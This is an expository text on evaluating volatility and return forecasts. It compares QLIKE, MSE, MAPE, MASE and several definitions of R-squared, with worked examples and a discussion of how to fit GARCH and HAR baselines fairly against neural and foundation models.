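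For an outcome y and a forecast h, QLIKE is y/h − ln(y/h) − 1, which is zero when the forecast equals the outcome and positive otherwise. If the forecast is half the outcome, y/h is 2 and the penalty is 2 − 0.693 − 1 = 0.307. If the forecast is twice the outcome, y/h is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. QLIKE therefore penalizes a forecast that is too low by a factor of two about 1.6 times as much as one that is too high by the same factor. At a factor of ten, the penalty is 6.70 for the low forecast and 1.40 for the high one. Squared error penalizes the high forecast more. For an outcome of 1, it is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 1 for a forecast of 2.

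QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, so a forecast of half the outcome gets the same penalty on a quiet day with a variance of 1 as on a turbulent day with a variance of 25. Under squared error, the penalty is 0.25 on the quiet day and about 156 on the turbulent one.

Many papers instead use the form

ln h + y/h

which differs from the first only by ln y + 1, a quantity that no forecast can change. The ranking and the gaps between models are therefore the same, but the percentage improvements are not. For an outcome of 1, moving from a forecast of 0.5 to a forecast of 2 lowers the loss by 0.114 in both forms. This is a reduction of 37 per cent in the first form and 9 per cent in the second. *Information Flow and Market Risk* warns against mixing the two. A reader who sees a percentage gain in QLIKE needs to know which formula produced it.

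The second form also explains the name. When a researcher fits GARCH by maximum likelihood with normal shocks, the log-likelihood of one day's return is, apart from a constant, −½(ln σ² + ε²/σ²), so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the average QLIKE on squared returns. A GARCH model fitted this way is therefore trained on QLIKE, and a network trained on squared error has an advantage over it when both are scored on squared error.

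QLIKE needs a positive forecast. GARCH always produces one if its parameters are positive, but a network or a linear regression can produce zero or a negative number, which the researcher then has to replace. The choice of replacement can decide the whole comparison. *Information Flow and Market Risk* raises any volatility forecast below 0.000001 to that value. If the actual annual volatility was 0.2, the ratio of actual to forecast variance on such a day is 40 billion, which would outweigh every other day in the test. The paper records each replacement, so a reader can check for this. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) uses the lowest realized variance in the fitting period, which is a much milder choice.

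Researchers sometimes put volatilities into the QLIKE formula in place of variances. *Fusing Narrative Semantics for Financial Volatility Forecasting* (2025) does so because its model forecasts volatility, and argues that the score still ranks models reliably if everyone uses it consistently. The loss is then smallest when the forecast equals the mean of the volatility proxy. That mean is close to the true volatility if the proxy is precise, but it is 20 per cent too low if the proxy is absolute daily returns, as with squared error on volatility.

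### How much one day counts

Suppose a test covers 1,000 days, and a model has an error of 40 on one day and 1 on each of the others. The total squared error is 1,600 + 999 = 2,599, and that one day accounts for 62 per cent of it. The total absolute error is 40 + 999 = 1,039, and the same day accounts for 4 per cent.

Under MSE, one day can outweigh all the rest. Suppose a model has an error of 40 on one day and 1 on each of the other 999. A second model reduces the error of 40 to 35, while a third reduces each of the other errors from 1 to 0.8. The second model saves 375 in total squared error and the third saves about 360, so the second has the lower MSE even though the third is 20 per cent more accurate on 999 days. In volatility data the decisive day is often a market crash that none of the models foresaw, and the model with the lowest MSE is then the one whose forecast happened to be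 highest that morning.

Many researchers have responded by reporting MAE or a similar measure, which is less sensitive to extreme days. Patton's results show that such a measure may systematically select the wrong forecast. QLIKE also gives extreme days less weight, but without this drawback. Suppose the outcome was 50 and the forecast 10 on the bad day, and the outcome was 1 and the forecast 2 on every other day. The errors are again 40 and 1, but the QLIKE penalties are 2.39 for the bad day and 0.193 for each of the others, so the bad day makes up about 1 per cent of the total.

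QLIKE is sensitive to forecasts that are far too low. A forecast of 0.01 for an outcome of 1 has a loss of 94, as much as the total from nearly 500 days on which the forecast was twice the outcome. Pollok describes QLIKE as trading robustness to such forecasts for robustness to extreme outcomes. His claim that QLIKE also wrongly favours forecasts with an upward bias needs qualifying, because with an unbiased proxy no biased forecast has a lower expected QLIKE than the true variance. QLIKE does favour the higher of two wrong forecasts that miss by the same amount. For a true variance of 1, a forecast of 1.2 has a QLIKE of 0.016 and a forecast of 0.8 has a QLIKE of 0.027, while their squared errors are equal.

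QLIKE also makes it easier to detect a real difference between models. In Patton and Sheppard's simulations it had the greatest power of the robust losses, meaning that tests based on it most often identified the better forecast. Both the noise in a proxy and the gap between two forecasts that differ by a fixed percentage grow with the variance, so if the variance rises tenfold, the noise in the difference between two squared errors rises a hundredfold. Under QLIKE that noise stays the same, so a few turbulent weeks do not obscure the evidence from the quiet years.

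### When two robust losses disagree

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, objected to using only robust losses. Each robust loss ranks forecasts on a proxy as it would on the true variance, but two robust losses can still give completely contradictory rankings, even without noise in the proxy. If the true variance is 1, forecasts of 0.7 and 1.4 have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.16, so the lower forecast ranks first. Their QLIKE losses are 0.072 and 0.051, so the higher forecast ranks first on that measure.

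Patton found such a case in data on IBM shares from 1993 to 2003. He compared two forecasts, the average squared return over the last 60 days and the RiskMetrics moving average with λ = 0.94. Over 2,500 days, the 60-day average had a slightly lower MSE, but the margin was well within what chance would produce. RiskMetrics had the lower QLIKE loss, and that difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level with all three versions of realized variance. The two losses also disagreed in a 2026 comparison covered in a later section, where foundation models led under MSE but not under QLIKE.

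Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that every loss that is consistent for the mean, including MSE and QLIKE, ranks two forecasts the same way if one forecaster has all the other's information and more, both use models of the correct form, and neither has to estimate parameters from limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss, and in practice they nearly always fail. In one of Patton's simulations, a series depended on its last five values, and the persistence forecast competed with a regression of the correct form whose coefficients were estimated from only the latest 100 observations. The persistence forecast won on squared error, but the regression won under consistent losses that give much more weight to large values.

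*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every loss that is consistent for the mean is a weighted sum of simple losses, one for each threshold θ. The simple loss is zero if the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of θ, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to θ. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight, while QLIKE gives threshold θ the weight 1/θ², so a threshold at a variance of 10 counts a hundredth as much as one at 1. MSE therefore mostly measures how well a model separates turbulent days from very turbulent ones, and QLIKE gives far more weight to distinctions among quiet days. The two losses can easily rank imperfect models differently, because one model may be better on turbulent days and another on quiet ones.

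A Murphy diagram plots each model's average simple loss against θ. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model is at least as good under every consistent loss. If the curves cross, the diagram shows which model has the lower average loss at each level of variance. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) notes that this method avoids the need to choose a loss in advance but may not identify a winner.

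Reschenhofer and colleagues propose two other losses, both based on likelihoods. One assumes a t distribution and is for daily returns, and the other assumes an F distribution and is for realized variance. They acknowledge that these losses, though less sensitive to extreme days, are not exactly robust to noise in the proxy. The new losses would also add two more rankings to those of MSE and QLIKE, so the disagreement would remain. Patton recommends specifying a single loss before anyone makes the forecasts. The choice of loss can depend on how the forecasts will be used. Someone who would lose money from underestimating risk has reason to use QLIKE, and someone whose costs grow with the square of the error in variance has reason to use MSE. A study not aimed at a particular user can report both, but a network that wins on only one of them has not been shown to be generally better.

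### Training on one loss and scoring on another

A model learns to forecast the statistic that minimizes its expected training loss, which is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every model on MAE but train their own model on absolute error and the competing models on squared error. The competing models then learn to forecast the mean but are scored on a metric that the median minimizes. For the same reason, a researcher who reduces a foundation model's forecast distribution to a single number should use the mean for MSE or QLIKE and the median for MAE.

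The choice of loss also affects decisions made after training. *Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) trains on the squared error of log variance, which penalizes a forecast of half the actual variance as much as a forecast of double. It notes that the policy with the lowest error of this kind on validation data (data set aside for choosing between versions of a model) may not be the best under QLIKE.

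Cipollini, Gallo and Palandri (2019), in *Realized variance modeling*, tested whether researchers should always train on the loss they will use for scoring, using data on 28 large American shares from 2005 to 2015. They fitted HAR and several other models to five years of data, forecast the next year, moved the window forward by a year and repeated this six times. For each model, they used four fitting criteria: squared error on variance, on volatility and on log variance, and QLIKE.

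For forecasts scored on QLIKE, fitting on QLIKE worked best overall. For those scored on squared error of log variance, fitting on the same measure was best in 87 to 95 per cent of cases. Fitting on squared error of log variance was also usually best for forecasts scored on squared error of variance or of volatility. A likely reason is that a few extreme days dominate a fit by squared error on variance, so the estimated coefficients depend heavily on which crashes fell inside the five years of data. Fitting in logarithms estimates a slightly different quantity, but the estimates are more stable. Patton describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which fitting on the scoring measure can do worse than fitting on a more stable one when data are limited.

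Their models had only a few coefficients, and their target was a precise realized measure, whose mean and median are fairly close. Hewamalage and colleagues also cite work on large collections of series where training on one measure and scoring on another made little difference. Neither finding carries over to squared daily returns, where the mean is 2.2 times the median. For a fair comparison on squared returns, the researcher can fit the baseline on the same loss as the network. HAR and GARCH have so few parameters that a standard optimiser can fit them to any of these losses.

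### Percentage errors and scaled errors

MSE and MAE depend on the units and level of the series. A researcher who tests a model on forty shares cannot simply average their MAEs, because the most volatile shares would dominate the average. One solution is the mean absolute percentage error, MAPE, which divides each absolute error by the outcome. MAPE is popular in business. In three of four surveys that Gneiting collected, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used it, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for squared error.

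Percentage errors work for quantities that stay far from zero, such as a country's electricity demand, but they fail on squared returns. On the 8 per cent of days when the squared return is below a hundredth of the variance, a perfect variance forecast has a percentage error above 9,900 per cent. If the closing price does not change, the squared return is zero and the error is undefined. In Gneiting's simulation, the absolute error averaged 258,000 times the outcome for the forecaster who knew the true variance and 14,000 times for the pessimist, who always forecast 0.05. A forecast of practically zero does better than either, because its error is about 100 per cent.

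Dividing by the forecast instead favours forecasts that are too high. The forecast with the lowest expected error is then 2.37 times the true variance, and in Gneiting's simulation an optimist who forecast 5 every day had the lowest error. The "symmetric" version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome, but it still penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. For an outcome of 100, the sMAPE is 67 per cent for a forecast of 50 and 40 per cent for a forecast of 150.

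A better method for comparing across series is to divide by a number that describes the whole series. The mean absolute scaled error is

MASE = (MAE of the model on the test period) / (MAE of one-step persistence forecasts on the training period)

For example, suppose one-step persistence has an MAE of 0.5 on a quiet share and 5 on a volatile one. Model A has test MAEs of 0.3 and 6 on these shares, and model B has 0.6 and 5.5. B has the lower average MAE (3.05 against 3.15), although its error on the quiet share is twice A's. A has the lower average MASE (0.9 against 1.15). On a single series, scaling never changes the ranking, because every model's MAE is divided by the same number.

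A MASE below 1 means that the model's error in the test period was smaller than the persistence forecast's error in the training period, though people often read it as proof that the model beat persistence. If the training years were calm and the test year includes a crisis, even an excellent model can score far above 1. Hewamalage and colleagues add that MASE is misleading at longer horizons because it compares forecasts many steps ahead with forecasts one step ahead. For a random walk with normal steps, where no method can beat persistence, the persistence forecast has a MASE of about 1 for the next day, 4.7 for the 22nd day and 3.2 on average over the 22 days. The remedy is to compute the persistence error at the same horizon, or to report the persistence forecast's own score on the test period alongside the model's.

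Like MAE, MASE favours forecasts of the median, so it rewards low forecasts of squared returns. The M5 forecasting competition used the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which replaces the absolute errors with squared ones and takes the square root of the ratio. For a single series, RMSSE is lowest when the forecast is the mean. QLIKE is a simpler option for volatility researchers because it is already free of units. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* averages it over eight stock markets with equal weights, and no market dominates merely because its prices move more.

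## R-squared and the forecast it is measured against

An MSE of 3 can be excellent for one series and terrible for another. R-squared has no units, but an R-squared of 0.6 does not necessarily mean the same thing for a share price as for a river's flow. Researchers use the name for several quantities, which can have very different values for the same forecasts, and the most common one depends on a reference forecast that the researcher has to choose.

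### Correlation, regression and error ratio

One quantity called R-squared is r², the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. It measures how close the points in a plot of outcomes against forecasts lie to a straight line, which can have any intercept and any nonzero slope.

Another comes from a regression named after the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz. The researcher takes the test outcomes yₜ and the forecasts ŷₜ and fits

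yₜ = a + b ŷₜ + error

by least squares. For an unbiased forecast of the right scale, a is 0 and b is 1, and a test can show whether the estimates are far from these values. The R-squared of this regression equals r². Andersen and Bollerslev's values for the mark and the yen were of this kind.

The third quantity, and the one that R-squared means here unless another is named, is one minus a ratio of squared errors:

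R² = 1 − (MSE of the model) / (MSE of a reference forecast)

For the five invented days in the first section, R² against the mean outcome was 0.46, while the squared correlation is 0.56. The regression gives a = −1.17 and b = 1.67, so it lowers the forecasts of 1.5 to 1.33 and raises those of 2.5 to 3 before the errors are measured. No forecaster could have made these corrections at the time, because estimating a and b requires the test outcomes.

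If the forecaster doubles every forecast, b halves and r² stays at 0.56, but R² falls to −2.17. A forecast that goes down whenever the outcome goes up can also have a high r², and only the negative b would show the problem.

The two measures are linked by an identity. Write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts (f) and the outcomes (y). With the mean outcome as the reference,

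R² = r² − (s_f / s_y − r)² − (m_f − m_y)² / s_y²

The first subtracted term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the second penalizes bias. R² can therefore never exceed r², and the gap between them is how much a forecaster could gain by rescaling the forecasts. In the five-day example, the two terms lower R² by 0.09 and 0.01.

A forecast with a much larger error than another can still have a higher Mincer–Zarnowitz R-squared. In *Introducing the σ-Cell*, Rodikov and Antulov-Fantulin (2023) tested a recurrent network with GARCH-like equations on the last 252 days of S&P 500 data up to March 2022. A competing stochastic volatility model, in which the variance has random shocks of its own, had a root mean squared error of 8.2 percentage points of daily volatility, about 20 times GARCH's 0.40. Yet its Mincer–Zarnowitz R-squared was 0.262, higher than the 0.252 of one version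 of the network, which had an error of 0.42.

An MSE is never lower than (1 − r²) times the variance of the outcomes, where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. GARCH's scores therefore put an upper limit on that variance. If both scores use the same volatilities, the stochastic volatility model's R², measured against the mean outcome, is at most −288.

The same study's Bitcoin results show a less extreme case. A GARCH variant that treats falls and gains differently had the highest regression R-squared of eleven models, 0.561, but its MSE was 71 per cent above that of a network with an R-squared of 0.548. Regression R-squared is still useful to someone who plans to rescale the forecasts, with a and b estimated on earlier data.

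### Changing the reference

Suppose models A and B forecast the same days and the researcher uses the same reference for both. Then

R² of A − R² of B = (MSE of B − MSE of A) / (MSE of the reference)

Changing the reference forecast changes the size of the difference in R² between two models but not its sign, so on one test set R² ranks models in the same order as MSE, whether the reference is the mean outcome or any other forecast.

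The sign of R² itself does depend on the reference. Suppose the test outcomes have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the training outcomes had a mean of 1, and the model has an MSE of 5. By the identity in the previous section, the MSE of a constant forecast is the variance of the outcomes plus a penalty for missing their mean:

- Test mean: the MSE is 4 + 0 = 4, and R² = 1 − 5/4 = −0.25.
- Training mean: the MSE is 4 + (3 − 1)² = 8, and R² = 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

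The test mean is the best possible constant forecast, but it is known only after the test period ends. A model can have a negative R² against it and still beat any constant a forecaster would have chosen in advance. The training mean is known in advance, but it can be too easy to beat. In the example, the level of the series rose from 1 to 3, so a model gets a high R² against the training mean just by adjusting to the new level. Volatility often rises like this between a calm training period and a turbulent test period.

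Other references affect R² just as much. In the GARCH example from the section on the target, the long-run variance is 1 and the target is the squared daily return. The table gives the R² of two forecasts against three references.

| Forecast | Against the mean | Against zero | Against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance each day (MSE 2.96) | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Constant of 1 (MSE 3.43) | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

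A constant forecast, which uses no information about recent days, has an R² of 0.37 against persistence because persistence forecasts squared returns very poorly. A perfect forecast has an R² of only 0.14 against the mean.

Averaging R² over several assets or years can produce a different ranking of models than averaging MSE, because each asset or year has its own denominator. Suppose the reference forecast has an MSE of 1 in a calm year and 10 in a turbulent one. Model A has MSEs of 0.9 and 10, and model B has MSEs of 1 and 9.8. B has the lower average MSE (5.40 against 5.45), but A has the higher average R² (0.05 against 0.01). Averaging R² gives each year equal weight, while pooling the squared errors lets the turbulent year dominate. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on what the researcher wants to measure.

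### Prices and returns

Papers that forecast share prices often report R² values above 0.95. Suppose a price moves each day by an unpredictable random step with a standard deviation of s. The persistence forecast then has an MSE of s². Over a test of n days, the variance of the price around its own mean averages about n s² / 6, so the R² of persistence is roughly 1 − 6/n. That is 0.976 for a year of 252 trading days and 0.994 for 1,000 days. R² rises with the length of the test even though no forecast has any skill.

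Subtracting today's price from a price forecast gives a forecast of the price change, with exactly the same error. Only the reference changes. For a typical test of 1,000 days:

| Forecast | MSE divided by s² | R² on prices, against the mean | R² on price changes, against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.0 | 0.994 | 0.00 |
| Foresees 10 per cent of the variance of each change | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
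| Twice the squared error of persistence | 2.0 | 0.988 | −1.00 |

An R² of 0.10 on daily returns would be remarkably high, but the same improvement raises the R² on prices by only 0.001. A model with twice the squared error of a persistence forecast, which repeats the last price, still has an R² of 0.988 on prices. In a 2026 audit of S&P 500 forecasts, covered in a later section, persistence reached a correlation of 0.9973.

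Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series and fitted several machine learning models to its daily changes. The forecasts looked almost the same as persistence, which repeats the series one step later and so seems to follow the outcomes closely on a plot. They note that real series such as stock prices and wind speeds come close to this behaviour, and that improvements over persistence are often only a few per cent.

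Returns have the opposite problem. They are so hard to predict that an honest R² is close to zero and often below it.

For a daily series that fluctuates around a stable level and has a one-day autocorrelation of ρ, a persistence forecast, which repeats yesterday's value, has an R² of about 2ρ − 1 against the mean. A regression on yesterday's value has an R² of about ρ². Brini found an average autocorrelation of 0.60 in realized volatility, which gives an R² of about 0.20 for persistence and 0.36 for the regression. A network with an R² of 0.30 on such a series would beat persistence but lose to a one-input regression.

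### The historical average and the equity premium

Economists have argued for two decades about how to measure small amounts of predictability in the equity premium, the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Earlier studies had found that variables such as the ratio of dividends to prices predicted the premium, but mostly by testing regressions on the same data they were fitted to. Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested these variables out of sample and found that none would have helped an investor forecast the premium better than its average up to the date of the forecast.

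Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, took up the challenge with this measure:

R² = 1 − Σ (rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ (rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

Here rₜ is the return in period t, r̂ₜ is the forecast from a regression fitted to data up to period t − 1, and r̄ₜ is the average return up to period t − 1. The average is updated each period, so it uses only returns that an investor could have known at the time. Campbell and Thompson calculated it from 1871 onwards, even for predictors whose data began decades later. The longer history favours the average, but they count this as a real advantage because investors had those earlier returns.

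At first, only two of their four valuation ratios had a positive R² for monthly returns on the S&P 500 up to 2005. They then added two rules based on investment theory, dropping the predictor if its estimated coefficient had the wrong sign and replacing any negative forecast of the premium with zero. These rules almost always raised R². When they took the coefficients of the valuation ratios from a simple theory of share prices instead of estimating them from past returns, the monthly R² ranged from 0.24 to 0.97 per cent.

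To show that such small values matter, Campbell and Thompson considered an investor who cares about the mean and variance of returns. The investor puts more money into shares when their expected return is high relative to their variance. Let S be the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, and let γ be the investor's aversion to risk. An investor who ignores the predictor earns an average excess return of S² / γ. One who uses it earns

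(S² + R²) / (γ (1 − R²))

When both S² and R² are small, the proportional gain is close to R² / S². The monthly Sharpe ratio of American shares since 1871 is 0.108, so S² is 1.2 per cent. A predictor with an R² of 0.43 per cent therefore raises the average excess return by about 0.43 / 1.2, or 36 per cent, although part of this is a reward for taking more risk. A large R² on returns should arouse suspicion, because a monthly R² of 10 per cent would multiply the investor's average excess return by more than ten. Campbell and Thompson call such regressions "too profitable to believe".

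They also cite a reason why an R² of zero can be mild evidence in favour of a predictor. If returns are unpredictable, the regression still estimates a coefficient whose correct value is zero, and the estimation error raises its MSE. With 240 months of data, the increase is about 1/240 of the variance, so the expected R² is about −0.4 per cent, a shortfall as large as many of the gains in dispute.

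In the published version of the 2004 paper, Welch and Goyal (2007) replied to a draft of these arguments. They accepted that investors could reasonably replace negative forecasts with zero, and that a small gain in accuracy can be valuable to them. They objected mainly that the gains had not lasted. With Campbell and Thompson's rules, the ratio of dividends to prices had a monthly R² of 0.17 per cent over the whole test, but −1.09 per cent over the last thirty years. For the Treasury bill rate, the values were 0.25 and −1.06 per cent. Much of the apparent success came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. Welch and Goyal also found that some predictors with a larger error than the historical average still improved the investor's results, because they led the investor to hold more shares in a period when shares did well.

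They adjusted R² downwards for the number of coefficients, but Campbell and Thompson did not do this out of sample. A model based on consumption, wealth and income had an R² of 0.40 per cent without the adjustment and −0.34 per cent with it. The adjustment makes sense in sample, where extra coefficients always reduce the error. Out of sample, errors in the estimated coefficients already raise the MSE, so the adjustment penalises the model a second time.

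Both sides used the historical average as the reference. They disagreed about whether a small positive R² over eighty years, largely due to a few of those years, is evidence about future performance. Later data favour the sceptics. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov tested the 17 original variables and 29 newer ones on data up to 2020. Most no longer had empirical support, though a handful still performed reasonably well.

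### Zero as the reference for individual shares

The historical average is a good benchmark for a whole market with a century of data, but a poor one for a single share with a few years of data. Suppose a share's monthly returns have a mean of 0.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent. A forecast of zero has an MSE of 100 + 0.8² = 100.64. The average of the last 60 months estimates the true mean with an expected squared error of 100/60 = 1.67, so its MSE is 101.67. Measured against this average, the zero forecast has an R² of 1.0 per cent, slightly more than the best of Campbell and Thompson's theory-based monthly regressions.

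In a 2020 study of machine learning and share returns, Gu, Kelly and Xiu used a forecast of zero as the reference, so the denominator of their R² is the sum of squared returns, with no mean subtracted. This reference gives a stricter test for returns on single shares, but it is the wrong choice for volatility because nobody would forecast a variance of zero.

In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) applied this measure to foundation models. Their data cover daily excess returns in 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023. The main test has 18 million next-day return forecasts for about 10,000 American shares from 2001 to 2023. They calculated R² for each of the 23 years and took the unweighted average. Their strongest conventional baseline was CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They refitted it every year on all earlier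 data.

They first tested two foundation models, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, as released (zero-shot), then fine-tuned both on financial data up to the year before each test year. They also trained smaller versions from scratch every year, using only financial data from earlier years. The table gives results from the November 2026 revision for American shares, with the last 512 daily returns as input. The last column is the annual Sharpe ratio, before trading costs, of a portfolio that each day buys the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and sells short the 10% with the lowest.

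| Model | R² against zero, per cent | Direction correct, per cent | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03 | 51.16 | 6.39 |
| Chronos (large), zero-shot | −1.37 | 51.01 | 2.92 |
| TimesFM 2, zero-shot | −2.80 | 49.82 | −0.18 |
| Chronos (large), fine-tuned | −1.89 | 50.27 | −0.32 |
| TimesFM 2, fine-tuned | −146.79 | 49.97 | −0.73 |
| Chronos (small), trained on finance | −0.59 | 51.36 | 5.42 |
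| TimesFM (20 million parameters), trained on finance | −14.75 | 51.12 | 3.61 |

Every R² is negative, including CatBoost's, so a forecast of zero for every share on every day had a lower squared error than any of these models. The foundation models did far worse with only five days of input, and zero-shot Chronos, for example, had an R² of −46.86 per cent.

A model with a poor R² can still have a high Sharpe ratio, because the portfolio depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size. The clearest case is Toto, another foundation model, which had an R² of −110.78 per cent and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 without any financial training. Its squared error was more than twice that of a zero forecast. Since daily returns are nearly unpredictable, its forecasts must have been about as large as the returns themselves, whereas a good forecast of a daily return is a small fraction of one per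 cent. Dividing all of Toto's forecasts by 100 would bring R² to within a few hundredths of a per cent of zero without changing the order of the shares.

With 252 days of input, fine-tuning improved the R² of Chronos from −2.49 to −1.85 per cent, but its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.30 to 0.07.

The Sharpe ratios do not show what an investor could earn. CatBoost's was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies, whose shares are expensive to trade, and 0.16 among the largest quarter. In the scenario with the highest trading costs, every model that Rahimikia and colleagues tested for costs had a negative Sharpe ratio. Still, the comparison shows that R² is a poor way to choose a model when the user needs only a ranking of shares. Adding global returns and company characteristics to the small TimesFM's training data raised its R² by 13.47 percentage points, to about −1.3 per cent, and its Sharpe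 ratio to 7.62, above CatBoost's.

### When to report R-squared

R² has no units, so it is useful for comparing how predictable different series are, or how predictable one series is in different periods. For realized variance, it can also be compared with the highest R² that noise in the proxy allows.

A reader can interpret an R² only if the paper gives the formula, the reference forecast and the data behind that forecast. The target also matters, since the same forecasts can score 0.99 on prices and zero on returns. If the researcher combined several assets or years, the paper should say whether by pooling the errors or by averaging the R² values. It should also give the MSE of the reference, which allows a reader to switch to another one:

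1 − new R² = (1 − old R²) × (MSE of old reference) / (MSE of new reference)

In the example with a training mean of 1, the model's R² is 0.375 against the training mean and 1 − 0.625 × 8/4 = −0.25 against the test mean.

In a paper that compares a network with GARCH, the most informative reference for R² is the GARCH forecast for the same days. R² is then the share by which the network reduces GARCH's squared error, and it is negative when the network's squared error is larger. This R² has the weaknesses of squared error, including sensitivity to a few extreme days.

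The same ratio works for QLIKE, but only in the form that is zero for a perfect forecast. In the form with ln h, losses can be negative, and the ratio can then favor the worse model. On the S&P 500, Rodikov and Antulov-Fantulin report a QLIKE of −3.868 for GARCH and −3.862 for their best network. Lower is better, so GARCH was more accurate, but one minus the ratio of the network's loss to GARCH's is +0.002, which wrongly suggests that the network was slightly better.

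## Choosing and fitting the statistical baseline

A network can have a high R-squared measured against a GARCH forecast either because the network is good or because the GARCH forecast is bad. Researchers can unintentionally weaken a baseline by giving it less data than the network, fitting it poorly or leaving its forecasts on the wrong scale. In one published table, GARCH has 193 times the squared error of a moving average, even though the moving average is almost a special case of GARCH.

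### GARCH(1,1) against its relatives

In *A forecast comparison of volatility models* (2005), Hansen and Lunde compared how well 330 ARCH-type models forecast about a year of daily variances for the mark-dollar exchange rate and IBM shares. For the exchange rate, they found no evidence that any of the more sophisticated models outperformed GARCH(1,1). For IBM, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than models with a leverage effect, in which a fall in price raises volatility more than an equal rise.

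A common model of this kind is GJR-GARCH, which adds one parameter:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + (α + γ Iₜ) εₜ² + β σ²ₜ

Here Iₜ is 1 if the price fell on day t and 0 otherwise. Take ω = 0.02, α = 0.03, γ = 0.10 and β = 0.90, with today's variance at 1. After a fall of 2 per cent, tomorrow's variance is 0.02 + 0.13 × 4 + 0.90 = 1.44. After a gain of 2 per cent, it is 1.04. The GARCH(1,1) example in the first section gave 1.24 in both cases.

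In the 2001 working paper, Hansen and Lunde found no model significantly better than GARCH(1,1) on either asset. Only ARCH(1), which uses just the latest squared return, was clearly outperformed. The published version used new realized variances for IBM. The result for IBM may have changed because a more accurate target makes real differences easier to detect.

The result for the mark is weaker than its reputation because it covers one currency pair and about 260 days, and a test that short can miss a modest improvement. For shares, the published result means that GARCH(1,1) alone is too easy a baseline. A network can use the sign of past returns, so it may beat GARCH(1,1) only because it has learned the leverage effect, which GJR-GARCH captures with one extra parameter.

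### Why HAR is harder to beat

GARCH estimates today's variance from one return a day. Suppose the market turns turbulent and the true variance jumps from 1 to 4, but the price happens to close where it closed the day before. The squared return is 0, and GARCH(1,1) with the parameters from the first section lowers its variance forecast for tomorrow to 0.02 + 0 + 0.90 = 0.92. Realized variance from five-minute returns would be near 4 that day, a volatility of 2 per cent. With the invented HAR coefficients from the first section, and volatility of 1 per cent on all earlier days, the HAR forecast for tomorrow is

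0.1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.05 = 1.47 per cent

compared with 1 per cent the day before.

If variance were constant, 78 daily returns would estimate it as accurately as one day of five-minute returns. In reality, it changes a lot over 78 trading days. HAR uses intraday returns, which gives it an advantage over every model that works from daily closing prices, yet it has only four coefficients and needs no special software. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, by Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, describes HAR as having largely replaced GARCH(1,1) as the standard benchmark.

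### Less information for the baseline

Many papers train a network on realized variance computed from five-minute returns and compare it with a GARCH model fitted to daily returns. If the network forecasts better, the comparison cannot show whether the network or the five-minute data is responsible. The data matter a great deal. In Andersen and Bollerslev's simulations, GARCH explained only half of the variation in the true variance, mainly because it used daily returns.

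The researcher can remove the difference in information by changing either the network's inputs or the baseline. If the network is trained on daily returns alone, GARCH is a fair baseline. If it is also trained on intraday data, the fair baseline is HAR or a GARCH model with realized variance added to its equation.

The same problem arises with other inputs. Networks often use the VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the coming month, along with trading volume or interest rates. HAR is a linear regression, so a researcher can add any of these as a term. If a network with the VIX beats a HAR model without it, the result may only show that the VIX is useful, which volatility researchers already know.

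### Too little data, or stale parameters

Fitting a GARCH model requires estimating how quickly bursts of volatility die away, and a short window contains few bursts. *Small sample properties of GARCH estimates and persistence* (Hwang and Valls Pereira, 2006) showed that maximum likelihood estimates of GARCH(1,1) are biased downwards in small samples. In many cases the procedure found no solution under the usual condition that no parameter is negative. The paper proposes at least 250 observations for ARCH(1) and 500 for GARCH(1,1). Xu and colleagues, whose comparison is checked in a later section, gave GARCH a window of 90 days.

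Underestimating persistence hurts forecasts most at longer horizons. Suppose the true α + β is 0.98, a short window gives an estimate of 0.93, and the long-run variance is 1 in both cases. After a shock, the excess over the long-run variance halves in 34 days under the true parameters but in about 10 days under the estimated ones. If tomorrow's variance forecast is 4, the forecast for the 22nd trading day should be 2.96, but the estimated parameters give 1.65. A network trained on ten years of data would easily beat this model, but so would the same GARCH model fitted to those ten years.

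HAR needs less data because ordinary least squares estimates its coefficients directly. When the true coefficients are stable, estimating k coefficients from n days raises a regression's expected squared error on new data by a fraction of about k/n, compared with using the true coefficients. HAR has four coefficients, so the increase is about 4 per cent with 100 days, 1.6 per cent with 250 and 0.6 per cent with 630. Extreme days make the increase larger, especially if the researcher fits variances without taking logarithms.

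Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, measured these effects on 1,445 American shares. They forecast the logarithm of realized variance from 2016 to 2021 with HAR models that differed only in the length of the fitting window and the number of days between refits. Longer windows generally gave lower errors, and the best length was roughly two and a half to four years. Refitting frequency mattered more, and they report a substantial loss of accuracy when they refitted every two or five days instead of daily.

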